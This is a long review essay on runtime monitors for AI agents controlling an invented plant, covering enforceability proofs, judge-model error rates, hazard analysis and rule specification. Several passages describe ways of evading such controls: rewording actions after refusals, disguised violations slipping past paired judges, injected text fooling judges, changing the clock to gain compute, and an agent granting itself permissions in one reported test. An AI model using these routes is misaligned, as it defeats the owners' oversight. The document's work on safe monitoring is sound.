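A deadline turns "eventually finish every batch" into a safety property. If the agent must finish each batch within eight hours, an unfinished batch breaks the rule when the eight hours run out. The monitor still can't enforce the rule, because the passage of time breaks it, and Schneider had already observed that no monitor can stop time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) builds this observation into the theory by dividing events into those the monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock or an administrator's decision to give somebody new permissions. One of the paper's examples forbids any login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins. Another example requires the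 system to answer every request within three time units. A monitor can't enforce that rule, because it can't stop the clock when an answer is late. In general, the paper shows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can block.

This matters for the plant's cap of 1,000 GPU-hours a day, because running jobs can push the total past the cap without any command that the monitor could have refused. The owners can make the same cap enforceable by requiring the agent to book a fixed number of GPU-hours before each job and having the scheduling software end the job when those hours run out. Then only a new booking can break the cap, and the monitor can refuse a booking.

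Basin and colleagues also asked whether a computer can tell from a written rule whether any monitor could enforce it. It can if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise violations, although the check may take a very long time for a complicated rule. They prove that no general procedure can decide this for rules specified as context-free languages, which can also describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

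### Exact rules for machines and computing

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents that use tools. Its monitor is a shield that cannot undo an action or queue one for later. The shield can base its decisions on exact tests, such as whether an address is on a list, and on a memory of stored values and counters.

Good(P) is the set of all finite histories that have not yet broken the rule P. Ray proves that a shield can enforce P soundly and transparently if and only if P is a safety property and the shield's tests and memory are enough to recognise Good(P). To enforce P, the shield keeps track of the history and blocks any action that would take it out of Good(P).

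Conversely, no transparent shield can enforce P if P is not a safety property. In that case, some endless run breaks P even though every finite beginning of it could be continued into a run that obeys P. If the agent proposes the actions of this run one at a time, a transparent shield has to allow each one, because the run up to and including that action could still turn out to obey P. The shield therefore allows the entire run, which breaks P. Ray shows that the same limit applies to shields that replace actions or make random choices.

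Such a shield can enforce fewer rules than an edit automaton because it can't hold actions back. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. The shield has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. Owners can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation first, since "no payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property.

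Both of the invented plant's non-physical limits satisfy Ray's conditions. The allowlist needs only an exact test of whether an address is on it. For computing, the shield keeps a counter s(d) for each day d, starting at zero. When the agent asks to book v GPU-hours on day d, the shield

- blocks the booking if s(d) + v > 1,000;
- otherwise allows it and adds v to s(d).

The shield makes no errors on these two rules if its tests read the right data and the agent can't bypass it. Each day has its own counter, so nothing has to be reset. But the date must come from a clock the agent can't change, because an agent that could move the date forward would get another 1,000 hours each time.

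Ray also asks whether software can check a set of rules for mistakes before a plant relies on it. A basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything, since a typing error can leave a cap that never applies. Ray proves that no program can do this for every possible set of rules. Two counters that can be raised, lowered and compared with zero are enough to imitate any computer program, so the check would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

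Caps, quotas and rate limits avoid this difficulty. Their counters only go up, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number, so a checker can treat all values above the cap as the same. This leaves a finite number of cases. If the same cap applies separately to a thousand suppliers, checking one supplier covers them all. The check can still take a long time, but it always finishes. Ray's class also includes rules that require an agent to prove its identity before it gets access, or that forbid it from sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

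A plant's rules could easily fall outside this class without anyone noticing. If the plant refunds unused hours when a job ends early, its counters go down as well as up. With a single cap of 1,000 whole GPU-hours, automatic checking still works, because software can try all 1,001 values of the counter. In a large rule book with unbounded counters, refunds could make automatic checking impossible, though a shield could still enforce each rule.

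Ray assumes that a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. That is reasonable for a refused booking or an undelivered message, but not for a tank that is still filling, so this theory doesn't cover the tank.

### Rules that need a judge

Suppose the agent has used up its GPU-hours and orders a simulation that an engineering supplier runs on its own computers. The supplier is on the approved list, the price is within the budget, and the plant's meter records no GPU-hours for the simulation. Whether the agent has gained computing power it was not meant to have depends on what it ordered and why. Commands to other sites raise the same problem. A message to a contractor may be an ordinary question, or it may lead somebody to shut down a machine in another town.

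Even after the owners have defined "elsewhere" and "excess", comparing an address or a number with a limit won't decide such cases. The plant needs a judge, a fallible classifier that estimates whether an action breaks a rule that no exact test can check. The judge, often a language model, scores the proposed action, and the shield blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A miss is a forbidden action that the shield lets through, and a false block is a permitted action that it stops.

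Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any miss rate β, there is a lowest false-block rate achievable with the same information, however it is processed. Better information can lower this limit. For example, a judge that reads the supplier's contract as well as the order could make fewer errors of both kinds, if it uses the extra text well.

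A second judge may catch few of the violations that the first one misses, because both can make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 5 percent of violations and falsely block 1 percent of permitted actions, and a shield blocks an action whenever either judge objects. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss only 0.25 percent of violations. Without that assumption, the pair could miss anywhere from 0 to 5 percent and falsely block from 1 to 2 percent of permitted actions. Ray tested whether disguised violations could get past a pair of language models, using selected cases that the judges had originally flagged. In 41 percent of those cases, a single rewording got past both models.

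### A year of alarms

Suppose the agent on the invented plant takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is out of bounds, and a judge checks them all with 5 percent misses and 1 percent false blocks. These error rates are better than those of most judges in Ray's tests. Ray gives a formula for the chance of at least one miss, which assumes that violations and errors occur independently:

R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

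Here q is the share of actions that are violations, β is the miss rate and H is the number of actions. Over a year, H is 365,000, so the chance of at least one miss is R = 1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.05)^365,000, or about 84 percent. The plant can expect 36.5 violations that year, of which the judge would miss about 1.8. Reducing the chance of at least one miss to 10 percent would require a judge with a miss rate of 0.29 percent.

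The judge would correctly block about 35 violations in the year and wrongly block about 3,650 permitted actions. If each block raised an alarm for a person to review, the reviewer would see about ten alarms a day, of which about one in 106 would be real. A reviewer who has found the last hundred alarms to be false may well approve the next one out of habit. HSE considers it typical for operators to fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. If reviewers wrongly released real violations at that rate, the chance of at least one violation getting through in a year would rise above 99 percent.

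Exact rules can do part of the judge's work. In the table below, the allowlist and the quota are assumed to stop nine in ten violations without error, leaving the rest to the judge.

| Arrangement | Chance of a miss in a year | Judge's alarms in a year | Alarms per real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, checking every action | 84% | 3,684 | 106 |
| Exact rules first, then the judge checks every remaining action | 17% | 3,653 | 1,054 |
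| Exact rules first, then the judge checks only 50 unclear actions a day | 17% | 186 | 54 |

In the second arrangement, misses become much rarer, but a smaller share of the alarms are real violations, which makes the reviewer's task even harder. Sending the judge only the actions that exact rules can't settle, such as orders and outside messages, helps more. The figures for this arrangement assume that those 50 actions include all the remaining violations. But a setpoint change that somehow reached a machine on another site would also be a violation, and it would never be sent to the judge.

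The assumption that misses are independent also matters. If all the violations in a year are of one kind, and there is a 5 percent chance that the judge cannot detect that kind, the chance of at least one miss falls to about 5 percent, but any miss means that all 36 or so violations get through. The average number of misses is unchanged. Independent misses are more dangerous for owners who worry about a single catastrophic command, while a shared blind spot is worse for those who worry about an agent quietly accumulating computing power.

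### Choosing the threshold from recorded violations

So far we have taken the miss rate as given, but in practice somebody has to choose a threshold and show that it keeps misses low enough. Ray adapts a method called conformal risk control, which needs n recorded violations. The shield sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th lowest as its threshold, where k is (n + 1) times the target miss rate, rounded down. If future violations resemble the recorded ones, the miss rate then stays at or below the target on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

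With too few recorded violations, however, k is zero and the shield has to block everything. For a target of 5 percent, that happens with fewer than 19. A guarantee covering a whole year of operation takes far more. Suppose the owners of the invented plant accept a 10 percent chance of a miss in a year. Ray's general guarantee allows for the possibility that every action is a violation, so they would need about 3.65 million recorded violations before the shield could let anything through. If they can rely on the figure of one violation in 10,000 actions, they would need only 364. At 36.5 violations a year, the plant would still take ten years to collect them, and the agent would presumably have changed by then.

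The guarantee also fails if somebody can alter the text the judge reads. For example, an outsider might hide text in a document the agent passes on to make a forbidden action look harmless. Ray proves that the risk over H actions can then rise by up to H times the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause. Owners could compensate with a stricter threshold only if they had a reliable upper limit on that increase, and Ray leaves open how to find one. This kind of deception doesn't affect the allowlist or the quota, because they don't rely on the judge.

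### Blocking changes what the agent does next

All these calculations assume that the agent's actions don't depend on the monitor's decisions, but an agent that meets a refusal may stop, try another route or reword its request. If it rewords a forbidden action after every block, and a judge with a 5 percent miss rate errs independently each time, the action has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts.

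Ray shows with a small example that no amount of data from unmonitored operation can reveal this behaviour. Two agents each propose an action that is a violation with probability q, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the shield allows the action, neither agent attempts anything harmful afterwards. If the shield blocks it, agent A attempts nothing harmful afterwards, but agent B proposes a second action that is a violation with probability p. Without a shield, the two agents produce identical records. To rule out violations completely, the shield must block one action from A and two from B. The expected number of non-violating actions it blocks is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. If p and q are both one half, the shield blocks twice as many non-violating actions from B as from A on average.

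Suppose the plant's owners ran a new monitor for three months in which it only logged the actions it would have blocked. They would learn its miss and false-block rates on the actions the agent took, but not how the agent reacts to refusals. To learn that, they would have to let the monitor block actions, ideally in a simulated plant first.

If the owners do have a model of those reactions, they can calculate when to block. In Ray's rule, the shield blocks an action if

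λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the weight the owners give to a violation, and w is the loss from blocking a permitted action. Γ is the extra loss expected later if the shield blocks the action instead of allowing it. When a refusal has no later consequences, Γ is zero and the rule reduces to a fixed threshold on p. If the agent tends to respond to refusals with worse actions, Γ is positive and the shield should block less readily.

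Ray calculated this exactly for a model in which the agent can try again once after a block. With the risk of a violation held to 5 percent, the best shield that stored the earlier score blocked an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run. The best shield that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. Storing the earlier score therefore cut the number of permitted actions blocked to about half that of a fixed threshold, at least in this very small model.

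### Ray's tests with language models as judges

Ray also tested real judges, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some of the text they read contains hostile instructions. In the first test, 23 judges scored the written instructions for 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray measured how often each judge scored a randomly chosen attacker's goal above a randomly chosen legitimate task. The judges ranged from 66 to 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better.

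With so few violations to learn from, all 23 judges could meet a target of 5 percent misses only by blocking everything. At a target of 10 percent, Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, missed 1 percent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate tasks. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to detect harmful content, missed 46 percent of the attackers' goals and blocked 10 percent of the legitimate tasks. An attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request, so a model trained to recognise offensive or dangerous text may not flag it.

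The test was hard for the judges because they were given only the instruction and not its source. In a separate test, Ray gave three small models 123 pairs of actions. The two actions in each pair were identical except that one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted text. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the action from untrusted text as riskier in almost every pair. One with 3 billion usually gave both actions the same score, and one with half a billion always did. Context therefore helps only if the judge is capable enough to use it. Ray also found that adding a short phrase that falsely suggested approval raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

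In the main experiment, Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 attack scenarios without a shield, then again with each of two shields.

| Condition | Proposed actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25% |
| Lighter shield | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24% |
| Stricter shield | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18% |

The stricter shield clearly worked, but it did so by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter shield's improvement could be due to chance. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a shield, the stricter shield blocked 85 percent of actions and cut the share of completed tasks from 26 to 16 percent. An industrial site that nobody is attacking would have actions blocked and tasks left unfinished in this way every day.

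Ray then reran 389 of the scenarios to compare individual outcomes. The stricter shield prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The lighter shield prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it, so it seems to have let new attacks succeed about as often as it prevented them. Ray attributes these new successes to blocked actions sending the agent down a different path. Some may be random variation, because the number of successful attacks without any shield also changed between the two runs, from 45 to 38.

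A judge's score on written instructions was a poor guide to how well it worked as a shield. On the banking instructions, Gemma 2 ranked 92 percent of pairs correctly, against 73 percent for the model behind the stricter shield. Ray then used Gemma 2 to block actions in the banking scenarios. Its most restrictive setting stopped 35 percent of the agent's actions and lowered task completion from 41 to 33 percent, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. The stricter shield prevented all 12, but it also blocked 91 percent of actions, so the two shields were not compared at similar blocking rates.

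The agent and the judges in these blocking experiments were small open models, far weaker than the best available in late 2026, and the tasks were office work, not factory work. A current model would probably judge better, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a plant could achieve now. But the agent would also be more capable, and might find more ways to continue after a refusal.

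## Studies of specification: how much of what is unsafe can be written down beforehand

Ray proves that a shield can enforce a cap of 1,000 GPU-hours a day without error, but the proof takes the cap as given. Somebody first has to decide that GPU-hours are the right thing to count. If that person overlooks another way to obtain computing power, the agent can still get more than the owners intended without breaking the cap. Designers of conventional plants have had the same problem for decades, and a few studies have measured how much these designers overlook.

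### Two methods for finding hazards

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) explains and compares two methods of hazard analysis. Engineers developed the older one, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for chemical plants in the early 1960s. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023), companies in that Australian state carry out a HAZOP during detailed design, with particular attention to the control and safety systems.

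A HAZOP team goes through the drawings piece by piece and states what the designers intended each piece to do. It then applies guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to that intention. For each resulting deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. One line of the worksheet for the invented tank could look like this:

| Intention | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Action |
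|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inlet valve closes within 3 minutes | Late | It takes 8 minutes | Wear | 8 cubic metres enter after the order to close, and the tank can pass 90 | Time every closure, and lower the shield's threshold if the valve slows |

This is the fault that the shield's model of the tank left out.

The newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a loss of control. It has four steps, and a line for the invented site could run through them as follows:

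| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the losses and the hazards behind them | Loss: injury to a worker at another company. Hazard: the agent's commands reach a machine whose operators do not expect them |
| 2. Draw who controls what | The agent sends commands through the monitor to a PLC, which drives pump 17 and reports its state |
| 3. Find unsafe control actions | The agent sends "start" to pump 17 after the owners have lent the pump to the site next door |
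| 4. Explain how this could happen | The pump kept its address, and nobody took it off the allowlist |

In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could cause a hazard: it is not given, it is given (as with the pump), it is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough.

Nothing breaks in the story of pump 17, and Heikkilä and colleagues see the treatment of such cases as the main difference between HAZOP and STPA. A HAZOP looks for departures from the design, so it assumes that a plant working as intended is safe, while STPA also covers systems that work as designed and still cause harm. STPA seems a better fit for an AI agent, since nobody has written down what the agent should do in every situation. But the STPA handbook suggests drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers control. An agent with a network connection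 can affect machines well outside that boundary, and the analysts have to remember to include them.

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a talk from Amazon Robotics, Negri (2026) uses an STPA to design a monitor for robots that carry goods through warehouses where people also work. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot's path leads into a restricted zone, and the planning software does not reroute it because its map is out of date. Negri derives eight safety requirements from the analysis, as well as a supervisor, still in development, that can slow a robot in stages or stop it.

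Those requirements barely address the out-of-date map. A general constraint forbids robots to enter restricted zones, but only one of the eight requirements lists this unsafe action among those it addresses. That requirement gives the human operator live performance figures and requires an investigation within 24 hours if they worsen. None of the eight requires anyone to keep the map of restricted zones current. So the written rules can omit even a hazard that the analysts found.

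### Two teams, one system

One way to estimate how many hazards a team misses is to have a second team analyse the same system. Britain's Ministry of Defence had two such teams when two contractors competed to supply equipment for a land vehicle. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the contractors' lists twice. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and spent almost the same number of hours on the related safety tasks.

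| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| At the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

Halfway through, each contractor had missed hazards that the other had found. Some were simple, such as excessive vibration, which was missing from one list, and inadequate ventilation, which was missing from the other.

Caseley and colleagues also estimated how many hazards both contractors had missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Biologists tag some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is tagged. At the end of the project, contractor 2 had found 35 of contractor 1's 40 hazards, or 87.5 percent. If the 41 hazards on contractor 2's list were also 87.5 percent of all hazards, the total would be about 47. The two lists together held 46, so the contractors would have missed only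 about one. The lists from halfway through the project give an estimated total of 67.5, with 11 or 12 hazards missing from both.

The final estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. If the system had another 20 hazards that neither team's methods could reveal, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 47. Matching entries between the lists also took judgement. For example, an auditor had to decide whether "human error" on one list corresponded to three separate entries on the other, and a different auditor did the matching at each stage.

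The contractors sometimes disagreed about how severe a hazard was, even when both had identified it. They gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but for two, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the differences, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, owners who put only the severe hazards into a monitor would end up with different rules depending on which contractor they had hired.

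Checking a hazard study against accident records is a harder test than checking it against a second team's findings. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier work by Suokas in which HAZOP had identified 71 percent of the hazards in accident reports. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better results from its own trials at several sites, in which two equally expert teams studied the same unit. The teams' findings overlapped by 80 percent, and each team missed 5 percent of the major accident scenarios that the other had found.

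The choice of method seems to matter less than one might expect. When Heikkilä and colleagues had separate teams apply STPA and HAZOP to a fleet of autonomous container carriers, the teams found mostly similar scenarios, although they had exchanged some ideas at the start and the study doesn't give counts. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues also got similar results in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, which applied STPA and FMEA, a method that lists the ways each component can fail, to a car's collision avoidance system. Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, but Heikkilä and colleagues object that the handbook gives no direct references for this.

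All of these systems had a fairly fixed set of functions. An agent that can write code and place orders has far more possible actions, so I expect analysts to miss a larger share of its hazards, though none of these studies measured that.

### The causes of 34 incidents

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) instead examines why control systems fail. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown of the report's 34 incidents in percentages, from which the counts below are calculated.

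| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44 percent figure is therefore correct, but it represents 15 of 34 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 29 and 61 percent. They probably weren't random, because HSE wrote the booklet to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and incidents with a clear lesson suit that purpose. The analysis also dates from the first edition of 1995. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) announced plans for a successor with more incidents, but the 2003 edition kept the old analysis.

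Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. Bowell and colleagues note that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both be right. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always think of a requirement that would have prevented it, so incidents tend to be classed as specification failures. The figures suggest that bad specifications were a common cause of failure even in systems much simpler than an AI agent, but they don't show what share of an agent's accidents better rules would prevent.

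A specification can also be precise but describe the wrong thing. *Chapter 33. Control* of *What Went Wrong?* describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm they specified measured only pressure. Designers could make the same kind of mistake when they specify "site" or "excess compute".

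### Where the site ends

The owners of the hypothetical plant made their list of 40 machines when everything was inside one fence. Suppose they now add four more machines.

| Machine | Inside the fence? | Owned by the plant? | On its network? | What the agent should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud controller for the packaging line | No | No | Yes | Run the packaging line |
| Delivery robot, while visiting a customer | No | Yes | No | Call it back |
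| Contractor's crane, in the yard for a week | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Boiler shared with the neighbour | Yes | Half | Yes | Draw steam, but leave the pressure alone |

The owners need a list of the commands the agent may send to each machine, sometimes with a time or place, because none of the three obvious definitions of "site" matches the last column. Defining the site by its fence would exclude the cloud controller and include the crane. Defining it by ownership would also exclude the controller, and defining it by network would include the crane and exclude the robot.

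Shared utilities also need a limit on quantity, because a list of addresses cannot stop an agent from taking too much through the valves on its own site. If a shared boiler makes 10 tonnes of steam an hour and the agent takes 9, the neighbour's machines may stop.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) deals with boundaries that move. It splits a written policy into spatial, temporal and semantic parts and checks each part with a separate monitor. The simulations cover medical evacuation, military supply and the handling of personal data, but the idea also applies to a plant. For example, a plant might have the rule "the agent may start a contractor's machine only on this site, under a current permit, and for the job on the permit". The spatial part concerns where the machine is and what it can reach.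 The temporal part checks that a permit was issued recently enough, and the semantic part checks that the text of the order matches the job.

For the spatial part, the monitor keeps a map of places and the connections between them. In one simulated attack, the agent tries to open a data feed to a partner organisation that must not receive a casualty's record. The monitor blocks the feed before the record moves, because the record could travel along it. A new connection can also create a risk on the invented site. If somebody connects one of the 40 machines to the neighbour's network, the agent can reach more machines even though the allowlist hasn't changed.

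Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula in metric first-order temporal logic, a widely used rule language, can express this kind of containment for networks of every size. For a known network, an engineer can write out all the paths, but that list is out of date as soon as a new connection opens. If the engineer sets a maximum network size, a formula can use the current connections instead. In a plant, I suspect the harder problem is keeping the record of connections accurate. A contractor can add a connection with a cable, and the monitor will miss it unless it can detect the change.

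In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, all three monitors were needed. With only one monitor, at least seven of nine attacks succeeded, and with the best pair, three did. With all three and a policy of refusing doubtful cases, no attacks succeeded and the monitors refused no legitimate run. They also made no errors in 400 randomly varied scenarios per military setting. However, Kekatos and colleagues designed the attacks against their own rules, and real attackers or agents would not limit themselves to actions those rules cover.

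They also found that three tools for creating, copying or summarising records could put a record in a forbidden place without passing the spatial check. This gap had nothing to do with how they had worded the rules. To close such gaps, plant owners would have to list each forbidden effect and every tool that can produce it.

### How much computing is too much

"Excess compute" could mean too many GPU-hours in total, too many GPUs at once, or any GPUs that the owners did not provide. These definitions can give opposite answers. The agent can exceed the daily cap on GPU-hours using only the site's own 64 GPUs. If it rents 600 GPUs for half an hour, it uses only 300 GPU-hours and stays within the cap, although it has had more than nine times as many GPUs as there are on site.

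The amount of computation the cap allows can also change without anyone editing the cap. If the owners replace their GPUs with ones three times as fast, the same 1,000 GPU-hours provide three times as much computation. And the cap doesn't restrict what the GPU-hours are used for, so an agent could use 900 of them on something unrelated to the plant and still comply.

Some large bursts of computing are legitimate. Suppose a gas detector goes off and the agent needs 400 GPU-hours to predict where the vapour will drift, but it has already used 900 that day. The cap would block a calculation that might protect people. The owners could add a reserve that opens during a gas alarm, provided the agent can't trigger the alarm itself. Or they could let a person raise the cap.

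The agent must not be able to authorize either exception itself. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' tests, the agent could use the tool that grants permissions, so it gave itself permission to release a record. The temporal monitor accepted this because its rule required a permission but didn't specify who had to issue it. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to count only permissions from someone other than the agent. A cap on computing likewise needs a clause requiring that someone other than the agent approve every increase.

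Paid services are harder to classify. Few owners would count a weather forecast subscription as acquiring computing power, even though a forecast may take a supercomputer hours to produce. They probably would count a rented server. One possible dividing line is who chooses the program that runs, which is the supplier for a forecast and the agent for a rented server. The owners could then let the agent buy finished results from listed suppliers and require a person to approve any service that runs code the agent supplies. A hosted language model still falls in between, because the supplier chooses the model but the agent can ask it to do almost anything.

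### Forbidding the bad or permitting the good

The owners can hardly list every machine the agent must leave alone, since that would include every machine outside the plant, so the obvious choice is an allowlist of machines it may control. For the process itself, a hazard analysis naturally produces a list of forbidden conditions, but a monitor using that list lets through any hazard the analysts missed. The owners can reduce this risk by also restricting the agent to temperatures, pressures and flows at which the plant has already run safely, though the agent then can't discover a better operating point outside that range.

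The two kinds of list fail in different ways when the plant changes. Suppose the owners replace two machines a month and take five days to update the allowlist. The agent cannot use the new machines for 10 machine-days a month out of about 1,200, or less than 1 percent. Somebody will quickly notice the idle machines. With a list of forbidden machines, the agent could use the plant's new machines at once, but it could also use any machine the neighbour adds, and the neighbour has no reason to report its purchases.

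The allowlist's weak point is its entries for machines that have been removed. If nobody deletes them, the list will contain 24 such entries after a year, and the network may have given some of those addresses to other equipment, as with pump 17. An expiry date would make the error visible, because the agent would lose access to any machine whose entry nobody had renewed. With 40 machines and a 90-day limit, engineers would renew about 160 entries a year. That is manageable, although a busy engineer might be tempted to approve a whole range of addresses instead. The seven incidents that HSE traced mainly to changes after commissioning suggest that maintaining the list deserves as much care as writing it.

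European law is about to apply the permissive approach to some autonomous machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consolidated text of May 2026. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy must not cause a machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

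This wording forbids everything outside the definition, but the regulation defines neither "task" nor "movement space". Annex III leaves the manufacturer to determine the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, as part of a risk assessment. For a robot arm, the movement space is a volume that a monitor can check. For an agent that runs a factory, a task such as "operate the plant" would permit almost anything. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the clause covers an agent whose language model no longer changes after training. The regulation largely excludes information technology equipment, so it is little help with the limit on computing.

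Section 3.3, on mobile machinery, comes closer to what the invented site needs. It allows a remote control system to affect only the machine and functions in question. The owners need the same pairing of machine and command for their crane and boiler.

### Rules that a model writes

Turning hundreds of such decisions into code is laborious, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes systems in which a model drafts a formal rule from a plain-English description and revises it through repeated checks and new prompts. Ferrando supports this use but argues that the draft needs formal validation and human review, and that a model should not enforce the rules.

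Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, models translated plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. The review covers work from 2022 onwards, so current models may well do better. But Dantas and colleagues note that translations usually have valid syntax even when their meaning is wrong, so a monitor would load the faulty rule without reporting an error.

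One example is the rule "the agent may start a pump only if an operator has approved it in the last ten minutes". A careless translation might check only that an operator has approved some pump in that time. This check would pass every test with a single pump, but in operation one approval would let the agent start any pump on the site for the next ten minutes.

Human experts make such mistakes too. Kekatos and colleagues had a rule that looked up permissions under one name when the agent sent a record directly and under another when it opened a data feed. Their hand-written tests missed the error, but randomly generated scenarios revealed it because the monitor refused all 33 legitimate runs in which the agent had permission to open a feed. Tests like these would also work for model-written rules, as long as they include plenty of permitted actions. Owners could also have two models draft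 each rule separately and use software to search for a case that one draft allows and the other refuses. As with two hazard teams, this would miss any mistake that both drafts share.

A correct translation is still of limited use if the rule language is too narrow. AgentSpec lets developers write rules about individual tool calls, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for it at moderate risk of bias. Kekatos and colleagues built their own control in the same style, which checked each call without reference to earlier ones. It allowed six of the nine attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate runs. The test was hard for this control because the attacks were spread over several calls, but an agent that takes over a machine step by step would present the same difficulty.

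### Why write incomplete rules?

An incomplete set of rules can still prevent many accidents. The tank limit works even if the owners forgot to write a rule about the boiler. Suppose the hazard analysis found seven in eight of the ways an agent could cause an accident, all equally likely, and the monitor stops every attempt to use one of them. Of 80 dangerous attempts, 10 would then succeed. Few other safety measures offer an eightfold improvement for as little work as holding some meetings and writing a list.

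That calculation treats the agent's attempts like random faults. If the agent looks for another way after each refusal, and finds an unlisted one half the time, another 35 attempts succeed and the total rises to 45. Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65 percent in one study of household agents, but had mixed results in a study of agents handling transactions. There, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest certainty rating.

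A refusal can also lead the agent to a safe alternative. In a simulation by Kekatos and colleagues, the monitor told a simple planning program which kind of rule it had broken. The program then finished the job within the rules in 80 percent of the 308 runs that included a refusal. In the rest, no permitted destination was available. The program did not try to get around the monitor, so the result provides little evidence about agents that do. But it suggests that a monitor should give reasons for a refusal, at least to an agent that is trying to comply.

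The owners can also decide in advance what happens in cases they haven't foreseen. If an order or an outside message matches no rule, the monitor can hold it until a person reviews it. That person's decision then becomes a new rule, so the same question needn't come up twice. Holding works only for actions that can wait, so the tank still needs its fallback.

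## Experiments in simulation and on benchmarks

Proofs and hazard studies do not show how well a monitor works while an agent is controlling a changing process. Researchers can test this in a simulator by injecting the same fault or attack hundreds of times, with and without the monitor, and nobody is hurt if the monitor fails.

The first experiments with shields used small simulated worlds. Alshiekh and colleagues tested theirs on a robot in a grid, a car, a hot-water tank and Pac-Man, and the shielded agents generally learned faster than unshielded ones. Jansen and colleagues used Pac-Man and simulated service robots, and reported that learning took orders of magnitude fewer attempts with their probabilistic shield. A very restrictive shield can slow learning, because it keeps the agent from trying moves that would have worked well.

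Alshiekh and colleagues warned that an agent that relied on the shield may choose unsafe actions if someone later removes it. Trainers can reduce that risk by penalising the agent for every action the shield overrules.

### Simulating a recovery plan before using it

Language models are trained before they are used as agents, so experiments with these agents mostly measure whether they can do their job while a monitor checks their work. The test closest to a process plant is in *From Detection to Action*, where agents propose ways to recover from a fault. The paper simulates a four-tank mixing unit, modelled on a laboratory rig in Hamburg, and a chemical reactor with ordinary control loops for inflow, level and temperature.

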